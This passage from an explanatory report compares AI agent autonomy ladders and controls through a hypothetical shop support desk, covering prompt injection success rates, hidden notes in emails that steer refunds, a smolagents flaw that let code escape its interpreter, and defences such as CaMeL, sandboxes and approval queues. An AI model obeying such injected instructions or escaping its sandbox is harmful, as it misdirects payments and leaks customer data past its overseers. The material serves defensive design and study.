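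Attackers can also keep trying. In a Gray Swan test, the success rate of prompt injections against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4.7% for a single attempt to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Developers sometimes publish too little to show this effect. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.8 included results for repeated attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 had a single score against known attacks and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

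Safeguards outside the model also affect how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A rate measured on a company's finished product may therefore not apply when another developer runs the same model in its own agent loop.

Training a model on known attacks can also leave gaps. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on two collections of successful attacks. In three of four comparisons, the copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In one comparison, its worst result was 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, against 11 for the other copy. The researchers thought this was partly because the larger collection contained many versions of the same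 few attacks. Their own training method stopped almost all ready-made attacks, but attackers who adapted over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

A model can also resist an attack and still do its job badly. In *INFUSE* (2026), an academic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in 8.4% of attacked runs, well below the 19.6% average for all the models. But its task success rate, as judged by another model, fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. For the shop, this could mean that a hidden note fails to get a refund but leaves an honest customer without an answer.

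Dongol points out that tests on known attacks can't show that no attack will succeed. Other researchers bypassed twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences were near zero. By contrast, if the refund tool isn't available after the model reads an email, no wording in the email can make the model call it.

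Even when the steps are fixed, it still helps if the model resists hidden instructions. A fixed plan can't stop a hidden note from corrupting the text of a planned reply, but a model that ignores the note will write the reply correctly.

### Choices before and after untrusted text

The ladders rank systems by how much the model decides, but these guarantees depend on whether it decides before or after reading untrusted text. The table compares two ways of handling the employee's request about ticket 12 with the router whose refund path pays whatever an email requests.

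| Version of the desk | What the model chooses before reading untrusted text | What it chooses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund router | Nothing | Whether the shop pays the amount in the email |
| Fixed plan | Which tools run, and in what order | The wording of the reply |
| Agent loop | The first tool | Every later tool and its inputs, and when to stop |

In both the fixed plan and the loop, the model chooses the tools and their order. A ladder based only on who makes those choices would rank the two together, even though a note in the ticket can make the model add a refund in the loop but not in the fixed plan. The refund router ranks below the loop, but its model makes its only choice after reading the email, so the email can influence that choice.

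As the action selector shows, a late decision can still be safe if every remaining option is harmless. A developer can therefore use timing to identify which decisions need protection, and the available tools to judge how much protection they need. A developer who lists a system's decisions, as suggested earlier for the mixed desk, can also note what the model has read before making each one. If the model chooses what to look up after reading a customer's email, the shop should assume that the customer may be controlling the choice, and offer only lookups it would let that customer run.

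## Is an agent that writes its own code the least controlled kind?

The ladders use three different abilities to define their top levels, and a developer can grant each one separately. Hugging Face gives three stars to any agent that writes its actions as code. LangChain and Google reserve their top levels for agents that add to their own tools. Mitchell and colleagues define their top level by code that runs beyond predefined constraints.

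| Ability | At the support desk | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an action as code | The model writes ten lines that look up forty orders and refund each one, and the lines disappear after the run | Which tools and libraries the code can use |
| Keeping new tools | The model saves those lines as a function and uses it on the next faulty batch | Whether an employee reviews the function first |
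| Running code without limits | The code can also open files on the shop's computer, install software and contact any website | Only what the computer itself blocks |

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It could write code but reach only the six tools and save nothing. An agent that requests tools in JSON could have nearly unlimited power if one of those tools runs any command it receives. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all of a programming agent's tools with one that runs code. Such an agent makes an ordinary tool request whose input is a program, so it fits Hugging Face's descriptions of both a two-star multi-step agent and a three-star code agent.

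Saving a tool can even make the refund desk more predictable. An employee can read the tool's ten lines of code and test them on old orders, and from then on that code decides each refund in the batch. But if the model wrote the code after reading a hostile email and nobody checked it, an instruction hidden in that email could affect every later batch.

### Why developers let models write code

The best-known reason to have agents write their actions in code rather than JSON is composition, since one piece of code can loop over forty orders. Hugging Face adds that code can store a result, such as an image, under a name for later use, which is awkward in JSON. Models' training data also includes a lot of code.

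Stored results can also save money. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from an online document into a sales record. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again in its next request, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes code instead, the program keeps the transcript in a variable and passes it on without the model reading it.

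Anthropic also has the agent open tool descriptions only when it needs them, which cuts token use in its example from 150,000 to 2,000. A desk with six tools would save much less because it has few descriptions to leave out. It would gain more from filtering records in code, as in Anthropic's example where the agent sees five rows of a spreadsheet instead of 10,000.

Keeping data out of the prompt can also protect customers, because the program can move an email address from one tool to another while the model receives only a placeholder. The model also can't follow instructions in text it never receives, but this protection ends once the code prints that text to the model.

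### From CodeAct to current models

The research that Hugging Face cites for code actions began with older models. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CodeAct, a method in which the model writes Python, receives the result or error message, and can then write more. They compared it with JSON and plain-text requests on 17 models. When a task needed a single tool call, code did about as well or better for most models.

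Code had a larger advantage on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, such as planning a trip. It had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer rounds on average when it used code. Weaker models didn't always benefit, and Claude Instant did worse with code (20.7%) than with JSON (31.7%).

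Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 tasks from an established test. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models. The other three, all from OpenAI, did much worse with code because of a formatting fault: they wrote the symbol for a line break into their programs instead of an actual line break. The newest models didn't have this fault. On tasks that needed very many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls above about 70 with JSON, while its scripts made all 100.

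The tools in this test were dummies that only returned their own inputs, so no script used a real result. When one call depended on another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself. The test shows that current models can write correct calls in code, but it does not show whether their programs handle results well.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested this with 42 simulated tools for work such as billing and customer support. The tools returned data and changed records, and a program checked those records afterwards. Three fairly small models did 119 tasks both with ordinary tool calls and with code. In another version, Rai removed the notes telling the model what each tool returns.

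| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with code | Success with code, without the notes | Tokens saved by code with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

The notes matter because a model that writes several steps at once has to write code that uses a result before it receives that result. If the program is written to handle one order and the lookup returns a list, the program fails. In a loop with ordinary tool calls, the model would receive the list before writing the next step and adapt. Rai wrote the notes by hand, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the results may not carry over to other tools. Gemma's small gain with code could be chance.

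For programming work, the choice of tools affected cost more than success. Yang and colleagues found that pass rates with the single code tool stayed within three percentage points of those with the usual tools. The code tool cut costs by 24.6% for Claude Code on computation tasks and by 19.9% for OpenAI's Codex on repairs to existing software. Costs showed no clear difference for Codex on computation tasks or Claude Code on repairs, though the code tool may have cost more for Claude Code on repairs, partly because changing a file through a script takes more text than using an editing tool.

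*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) extends the comparison to robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, and reports that writing code had a 14% higher success rate than tool calling and used 65% fewer tokens. Each piece of code carried out an average of 2.1 physical actions, such as moving or grasping, compared with 0.65 for each model call in the tool-calling version. The code could also retry a failed grasp without another model call.

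Running more actions per model call saves money but gives the model and any human supervisor fewer chances to notice a mistake. None of these comparisons counted harmful actions. The security study *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that code cut tokens and delay but gave attackers more ways to attack. It describes 16 classes of attack, one of which uses the error messages an agent reads when it repairs a failed program. If an attacker can influence the message, the repaired program may do what the attacker wants.

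### How developers contain the code

The simplest limit on an agent's code is a list of libraries it may load. A restricted interpreter goes further by blocking any operation its rules don't allow. A container separates the code from the files and other programs on the same computer, and a remote sandbox runs the code on a different machine.

By default, smolagents runs the model's code in a restricted interpreter on the developer's own computer. According to a 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, this interpreter allows only the libraries the developer lists, caps the number of operations to prevent endless loops, and performs no operation that isn't defined in advance. Hugging Face had never seen it allow damage, but warned that it was "not watertight". If a developer allows an image library, for example, the model's code could fill the hard drive with thousands of images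 using only permitted operations.

Attackers could also bypass the rules. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in smolagents 1.14.0 that let attackers use approved libraries and functions to run any code on the host computer. One careless rule can therefore defeat a restricted interpreter. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists version 1.17.0 as the fix, so the flaw doesn't affect the current version.

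Hugging Face now relies less on the interpreter for security. In an April 2025 post about additional checks, it warned that running a model's code locally is "NEVER 100% safe", even with those checks. The *smolagents documentation* describes isolating the code from the local computer as the only secure way to run it. By June 2026, Hugging Face supported Docker containers and sandboxes from Modal, Blaxel and E2B.

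Running the code in a sandbox protects the shop's computer, but if the code can call the refund tool from there, it can still issue forty wrong refunds. Moving the tool into the sandbox may also mean moving the password for the payment service, where malicious code might read it.

A sandbox also doesn't necessarily stop data from leaving. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the developer lets code in a remote sandbox use `requests`, a library for contacting websites, because the agent needs it to read web pages. At the support desk, the same library would act as a seventh tool, because code influenced by a hidden note could send customers' addresses to any website. The shop would also have to restrict the sandbox's network connection.

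A compiler can also check an agent's code before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, a system that does this for each piece of Scala code the agent writes. The code can reach files and other outside resources only through one library, which the developer controls. The compiler rejects code that tries to open the file system while processing data marked as classified, because that code could write the data somewhere else.

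This kind of check is easier with code than with a loop of single tool calls. A program or an employee can examine the whole script for the forty refunds before the first payment, whereas in a loop the model doesn't write the fortieth request until it has received the first 39 results. But the compiler can't check whether the customers deserve their refunds.

### Code written before the email is read

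An agent in smolagents normally writes new code at every step, after reading the results of the last one. In code-then-execute, a design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model instead writes its whole plan as a program before the system reads any untrusted text. The program can call tools and pass the text to a quarantined model, but the text can't add code to the program.

CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his dual model design. Suppose an employee asks the desk to tell the customer on ticket 12 when order 4471 will arrive, using the address in the ticket. A simplified program might be:

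```
ticket = read_ticket(12)
address = quarantined_model("Find the customer's email address", ticket)
order = look_up_order(4471)
send_email(to=address, text=order.delivery_date)
```

CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes the program in a restricted version of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter starts the program and fetches the ticket, which the privileged model never sees.
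3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and must answer with something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that `address` came from the ticket, so it is untrusted. Labels on each value, called capabilities, record its source and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the shop's rules. If the address belongs to a known customer, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the employee.

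If a hidden note made the quarantined model return an attacker's address, the dual model design alone would send the delivery date to that address. CaMeL would stop before sending it. FIDES uses similar labels, but its planning model can keep choosing tools during the run, whereas CaMeL's program already contains every tool call that can happen.

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of attacks on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, but they don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the rules about who may receive what, and strict rules leave employees with more emails to approve. Willison considers CaMeL the first defence he has seen with a credible claim to strong guarantees, but he is nervous about ordinary users writing security rules.

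CaMeL's design could also reduce costs and improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the shop's own computer could read the tickets. The company that runs the larger planning model would never receive their contents.

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) judged that a program written in advance could do every task in WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. They judged that 81% of the tasks needed no language model while the program ran. But they didn't build an agent to test this, and their estimate assumes that every website offers a complete set of named functions, such as "add to basket", which most websites don't.

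Without such functions, a fixed program is less secure than it appears. A web agent usually works by clicking and typing, and a click at the same point on the screen can open a product on one page and buy it on another. AgentDojo's tools have names and known effects, so success there doesn't show how well CaMeL would work in a browser. The desk's six tools are more like AgentDojo's.

Even with well-defined tools, untrusted text can affect the outcome. A program might contain the line "if the customer reports damage, issue a refund", with a quarantined model deciding whether the ticket reports damage. A note hidden in the ticket could change the model's answer and cause a refund. Piet and colleagues distinguish this from an attack that makes the agent do something outside its program, such as sending out customer records. CaMeL might still block the refund, but only if someone had written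 a rule for it.

These programs are a counterexample to the claim that agents that write their own code belong at the top of the ladder. The table compares how four versions of the desk handle an employee's request about an old ticket.

| Version of the desk | Stars | When the model chooses the actions | What a hidden note in the ticket can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop over the six tools | 2 | At each step, after reading earlier results | Trigger any of the six tools |
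| CaMeL program | 3 | Before the ticket is read | Change values or branches, within the shop's rules |
| Code agent in a sandbox with the six tools | 3 | At each step, after reading earlier results | Trigger any of the six tools, many times in one step |
| Code agent without limits | 3 | At each step, after reading earlier results | Also reach the shop's files, passwords and network |

CaMeL ranks above the loop on Hugging Face's ladder, although a hidden note has less influence over what CaMeL does. This protection comes from when the model writes the program and how the interpreter runs it. Like any fixed plan, the program loses this protection if the privileged model reads the customer's email before writing the program.

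### Hugging Face's library and its researchers

The default agent in Hugging Face's library writes code, while Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the company, argue that nobody should develop agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". These positions are compatible if the library's agent writes and runs code only within predefined constraints. Even if they conflict, different people wrote the library and the argument, and researchers don't have to agree with their company's products.

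The default smolagents agent works under constraints set in advance. The developer chooses its tools and permitted libraries, and the interpreter rejects operations outside its rules. An agent would go beyond these constraints if a developer removed them or if its code escaped the interpreter, which attackers could make happen in version 1.14.0. Someone who accepts Mitchell and colleagues' argument could therefore use the library, but would have good reason to run the agent's code in a sandbox instead of the default interpreter.

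The damage an agent can do depends more on what it is allowed to reach than on whether it writes code. If the desk's code can reach only the six tools, a loop that requests one tool at a time could issue the same refunds and send the same emails, given enough rounds. If the code can reach everything on the shop's computer, it can do things that no sequence of the six tools could, such as copying passwords or deleting the order records. An agent that requests tools in JSON could do those things too if the developer gave it a tool for running any command.

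Whether an agent writes code still matters, because code makes constraints harder to enforce. If an agent has six named tools, the surrounding program can reject any other name. An interpreter that runs the agent's code has to block every harmful combination of operations in a language designed to express almost anything. The flaw in smolagents came from combinations its developers had missed.

Mitchell and colleagues' definition is also not precise enough. Nearly all software runs under some predefined constraint, if only the permissions of the user's account, so on a strict reading almost no agent would be fully autonomous. Their ladder, on the other hand, understates human control. It says people control "nothing" at the level where agents write code, which isn't true of CaMeL or of a code agent in a well-configured sandbox. Their argument is much stronger against giving a model's code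 unrestricted access than against letting a model write code.

A developer can make the qualifier precise by listing what the code may access and enforcing the list outside the code. For the batch of faulty kettles, the list could contain the order lookup, the refund tool, forty order numbers and a limit of £1,400 in total refunds, with no network access except through the two tools.

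## Which parts of control do the ladders leave out?

A system's level on a developer ladder doesn't depend on any of the limits the shop listed for the faulty kettles. It also doesn't depend on whether an employee approves each payment, whether a screen shows what the agent is doing, or whether anyone can cancel a refund. Several research groups have proposed rating these parts of control separately, and their ratings help show how much a single level leaves out.

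### Five attributes in the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agent programs by reading their source code, which costs less than running the programs and avoids any harm they might do during a test. They define autonomy as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and they split it into five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, determine a system's impact, and the other three concern oversight.

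| Attribute | Least autonomous | Middle | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up in advance | Any code the model writes |
| Environment | A container with further limits, for example on internet access | A container | The internet and the local computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, with a limit on rounds | Flexible order, no limit |
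| Human involvement | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | A dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Orchestration is the closest to what the ladders rank, because a fixed order resembles a chain and a flexible one resembles an agent loop. The match isn't exact, because Cihon and colleagues rated orchestration by checking the code for a limit on the number of rounds or automatic replies. They would give the support desk's loop the middle rating with a 20-step limit and the highest without one, while Hugging Face gives it two stars either way. The actions attribute overlaps with Hugging Face's ladder mainly at the top, where both include systems that run their own code. Environment, human involvement and observability have no counterpart on the ladders.

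Three researchers rated ten open-source applications built with AutoGen, one of the two frameworks that Microsoft's Agent Framework has since replaced, and agreed on the ratings. Three of the applications show how much the attributes can differ.

| | Composio | GraphRAG_Ollama | GPT-Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Fixed | Fixed | Flexible, no limit |
| Actions | Any code | Tools set up in advance | Any code |
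| Environment | Unconstrained | Constrained | Unconstrained |
| Human involvement | Never consults the user | Always consults the user | Always consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations | Logs | Logs |

Composio and GraphRAG_Ollama both have the lowest orchestration rating, but Composio can run any code outside a protected container without asking anyone, while GraphRAG_Ollama uses preset tools in a restricted environment and always consults its user. The only other application among the ten that always consults its user is GPT-Academic, which has the highest orchestration rating. The seven that never consult the user include applications at all three orchestration levels.

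The rating of GraphRAG_Ollama is questionable. Cihon and colleagues write that one of its agents involves a person while the agents that do the work don't, and their scoring rules give such a mix a middle rating. That rating would narrow the contrast with Composio but not remove it.

### How far ten applications can go

Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently the three researchers rated the applications. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but lower for environment (0.60), observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so it is hard to tell from the AutoGen code alone what an application can do.

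Kappa can also be low because nearly everything in a sample gets the same rating. For actions, eight of the ten applications got the highest rating and two got the middle one. If each researcher's ratings had the same spread as the consensus ratings, two researchers would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 80% agreement for orchestration. Actions may therefore have been little harder to rate than orchestration, but the sample has too little variety to be sure.

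Ten applications from one framework can't show how often orchestration differs from the other attributes. Cihon and colleagues chose five for their popularity and five for their significance, not at random. Some, including Composio, are platforms on which users build their own agents, so a rating may not apply to every agent built there. One clear pair in the pilot is still enough to show that the attributes can differ.

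Reading code also reveals little about how a person and an agent work together. In AutoGen, one agent can talk to the user while several others work without human input, so the code can include a person who sees very little of what happens. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

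### Five roles for the person

Four months later, Feng, McDonald and Zhang published *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They base their five levels on the user's role instead of the code, and name each level after that role.

| Level and role | What the person does | At the support desk |
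|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | An employee handles the email and has the agent look up the order |
| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The employee phones the courier while the agent drafts a reply |
| 3, consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks whether to offer a refund or a new kettle |
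| 4, approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and signs off consequential actions | The employee confirms a £35 refund |
| 5, observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The employee sees the refund after the shop has paid it |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent that has the same model, tools, computer and task at every level. In their account, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can make a strong agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work.

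The desk's loop could also be used at all five levels and keep its two stars, although its rating on a developer ladder might differ at the operator level, where the person takes over much of the planning.

A person's role also gives little indication of how well they perform it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that approvers may lose interest and approve actions without thinking. They compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single approval to do so. The risks are similar if the second agent's user simply clicks "yes", though a company's safety framework might treat the first agent as more dangerous.

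They also propose a test of an agent's level. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then allows approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines the level. This makes the level depend on capability again. Suppose a shop leaves its desk unattended, and the desk gets a third of its refunds wrong. The desk would fail the round without help and could get a lower autonomy rating, even though nobody supervises its real work. A shop would also want to know how much supervision an agent gets in use, which the test doesn't measure.

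*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the five roles to 30 widely used products and finds that most span more than one level. It places ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at Level 5 once events trigger that agent automatically. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without approval. A customer can therefore change a person's role from approver to observer by changing how an agent starts, without changing its tools.

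An observer also has less control if the off switch is missing or stops more than they want. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four others that act autonomously, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones.

Scales of this kind disagree with each other as much as developer ladders do. Lassiter and Bent compare several. At Level 3, the system performs most tasks independently on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, while the person and the AI are equal collaborators on Morris and colleagues' scale. The word "consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at Level 3 of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

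### Reach, reversibility and permission

An approver can refuse a refund, but the role alone doesn't set the largest amount the tool can pay or determine whether the shop can get the money back. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's capacity to act as a separate property, which they call agency. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, yet it has high autonomy if it does thousands of sums in the background without supervision. (Hugging Face uses "agency" for the model's influence on the program, which is different again.)

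In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta turn agency into a second scale with five levels. A system at Level 1 works only with the text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and Level 3 adds reading from outside sources. Level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and Level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment. On this scale the refund router is at Level 5 and the read-only loop is at Level 3, the opposite of their order on the developer ladders.

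Safin and Balta expect the two scales to be partly linked in practice. The less a person supervises a system, the fewer errors they can correct, so the system's actions should be less powerful. A system that only monitors new laws could run alone, while one that updates official records might need a person to start each action. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch and is not based on measurements.

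How reversible an action is depends on more than the tool. Safin and Balta give the example of a public body whose system emails incoming documents to the department responsible. They rate this as reversible, partly because someone in the department will notice a document that doesn't belong there. At the support desk, the same tool could email a customer's home address to a stranger, which can't be undone.

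Other 2026 proposals separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the oil company ExxonMobil with five levels of capability and five of allowed autonomy. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets an upper limit on the autonomy they may allow. They then choose an autonomy level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

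One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of pursuing this goal on its own (Level 4), but the company limits it to Level 3, where a person supervises its work and approves consequential actions. Unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of Level 3 but may only give advice (Level 2), because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

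In both cases, the allowed level depends on reversibility and on whether anyone can check the result, and it could change without a new model. Zheng and colleagues' upper limit is harder to defend. At their lowest capability level, a system may act only when a person calls it. Taken literally, this would stop a simple spam filter from working unattended, even though it needs little reasoning to do its job well. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's account fits such cases better, because under it a weak agent can run alone on simple work.

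For programming agents, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) divides authority into four tiers:

- reading and explaining code
- proposing a change
- editing and running tools in a sandbox
- affecting shared code, passwords or software in use

It adds that evidence good enough for the lowest tier isn't good enough for the highest. At the shop, a test showing that the desk correctly answers questions about parcels would be a poor reason to let it pay refunds.

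*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate glossary entries for the loop that distinguishes an agent from a workflow, for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach, and for how independently the agent acts. Developer ladders mainly rank systems by the first of these.

### One support desk, two configurations

Suppose the shop sets up the same loop in two ways. Both use the same model and the same six tools, run in the same container, and stop after at most 20 steps.

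In the supervised version, the refund tool pays no more than the recorded price of the order, up to £50 per email. Refunds and outgoing emails wait in a queue until an employee approves each one, and the employee can follow every run on a screen. In the unattended version, the tool pays whatever amount the model enters, and refunds and emails go out immediately. A log records each step, but nobody reads it unless a customer complains.

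The table applies the published definitions to both versions.

| Rating | Supervised | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, current ladder | Two stars | Two stars |
| Chase, July 2024 | State machine | State machine |
| Cihon and colleagues, orchestration | Middle | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues, actions | Middle | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues, environment | Middle | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Middle | Most autonomous |
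| Cihon and colleagues, observability | Least autonomous | Middle |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang, user's role | Approver | Observer |
| Safin and Balta, agency | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The developer ladders give both versions the same rating, as would NVIDIA's security ladder. The other scales account for the employee, the screen and the queue, which lets the shop discard a wrong refund before any money moves, but none of them records the £50 limit. Cihon and colleagues' actions rating is the same because both versions use tools set up in advance. The agency scale would rate a £50 refund and a £5,000 refund the same if both went out immediately, because both are costly to recover. The shop has to record the limit separately, whichever scale it uses.

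Each of these controls deals with a different failure. If a hidden note asks for £5,000, the supervised version's refund tool rejects the request, even if the employee is distracted. If a customer falsely claims that a £35 kettle arrived broken, the request is within the limit, so only the employee might notice something odd. If the employee approves it anyway, the record of the run may help the shop spot a second claim from the same address. The unattended version would pay in both cases, and the shop could find out only from its log or its bank.

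The ratings leave out the time that supervision takes. At 200 refunds a day and 30 seconds for each check, an employee would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on approvals. Safin and Balta call a limit inside a tool "tool fencing" and note that it works regardless of what the model does, so a developer who limits an agent this way may be able to supervise it less. For example, the shop could pay refunds under £20 automatically and send only the larger ones to the employee.

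Code should apply that £20 threshold. Safin and Balta also describe "escalation", in which the agent judges when it needs a person. This saves time if the model is good at recognising difficult cases. But someone could use a hidden note to influence that judgement too, for instance by telling the model that the manager has already looked into the claim.

### A short level or a longer description?

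Zheng and colleagues make the best case for keeping scales short. At a large company, the people who review AI systems include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers. If a framework is too complex, they may apply it inconsistently or ignore it. Zheng and colleagues therefore want a few clearly described levels, with informal names such as "eyes on" for supervised work and "mind off" for delegated authority.

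Longer descriptions become unwieldy. Five attributes with three ratings each allow 243 combinations, and the ten AutoGen applications alone had eight different ones. A full profile of an agent could be longer still, so few developers would fill it in and even fewer customers would read it. For tool use alone, Lassiter and Bent list ten measures from a single benchmark.

Adding the ratings together would again produce a single number, but a misleading one. If each of Cihon and colleagues' ratings counts for 0, 1 or 2 points, with 2 for the most autonomous, four of the ten applications score six. These include Composio, which runs any code outside a container, and AutoTx, which uses preset tools inside one. To make the total meaningful, someone would have to decide how much logging makes up for unrestricted code.

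Simplicity doesn't require a single scale, however. Zheng and colleagues use two and report that their five-level structure has been practical. A description can also stay short if it covers only the tools that matter, which at the support desk are the email and refund tools. For each tool, the shop could write down its limit, who approves its use, whether the shop can undo the action, and who can see and stop it. A lawyer could read those eight short answers in a minute. A developer choosing a framework or planning tests would still find the ladder level useful, because it describes how the program runs.

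Short answers can be wrong if a control covers only one way of reaching a tool. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agent projects and recorded approval, sandboxing and permission rules separately. In 148 of them, an agent's commands could affect the computer it ran on. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had sandboxing, so at least 34 had the first without the second.

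In 123 of the projects, Dai and colleagues also found that an action checked in an interactive mode might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. They present these as situations for developers to review, not as proven faults. They recorded whether a control was present, not whether it worked. The support desk could develop the same problem if the shop added a chat window that used the same loop. Refunds requested there might bypass the queue built for emails, and "an employee approves every refund" would no longer be true.

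## What do deployments and incidents show about level and control?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs the same agent loop whether its user approves every command or none. Anthropic's usage data show how much this supervision varies.

### How people supervise the same agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns each lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January that cutoff had risen to more than 45 minutes. The cutoff fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

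At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

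Watching suits programming, where the user can usually test a change and discard it before release, better than it suits the support desk's refunds.

How much the user steers varies as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A novice's prompt set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. A ladder gives all these sessions the same level, however much of the work the user specified. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably had the least supervision.

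One product can also run at more than one level. Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name, reports that 81% of its heaviest users had its agent start subagents in late June 2026, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. On Hugging Face's ladder, starting subagents turns a multi-step agent into a multi-agent system. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's rival product, Codex. Buteau, citing that paper in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, reports that about two-thirds of outside users never ran two Codex sessions at once during the study week, while 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff managed five or more agents at a time. People can't watch each agent as closely when they run five as when they run one.

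People don't always check the finished work either. In a small sample of 230 accepted code changes by agents, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor.

### How much approval catches

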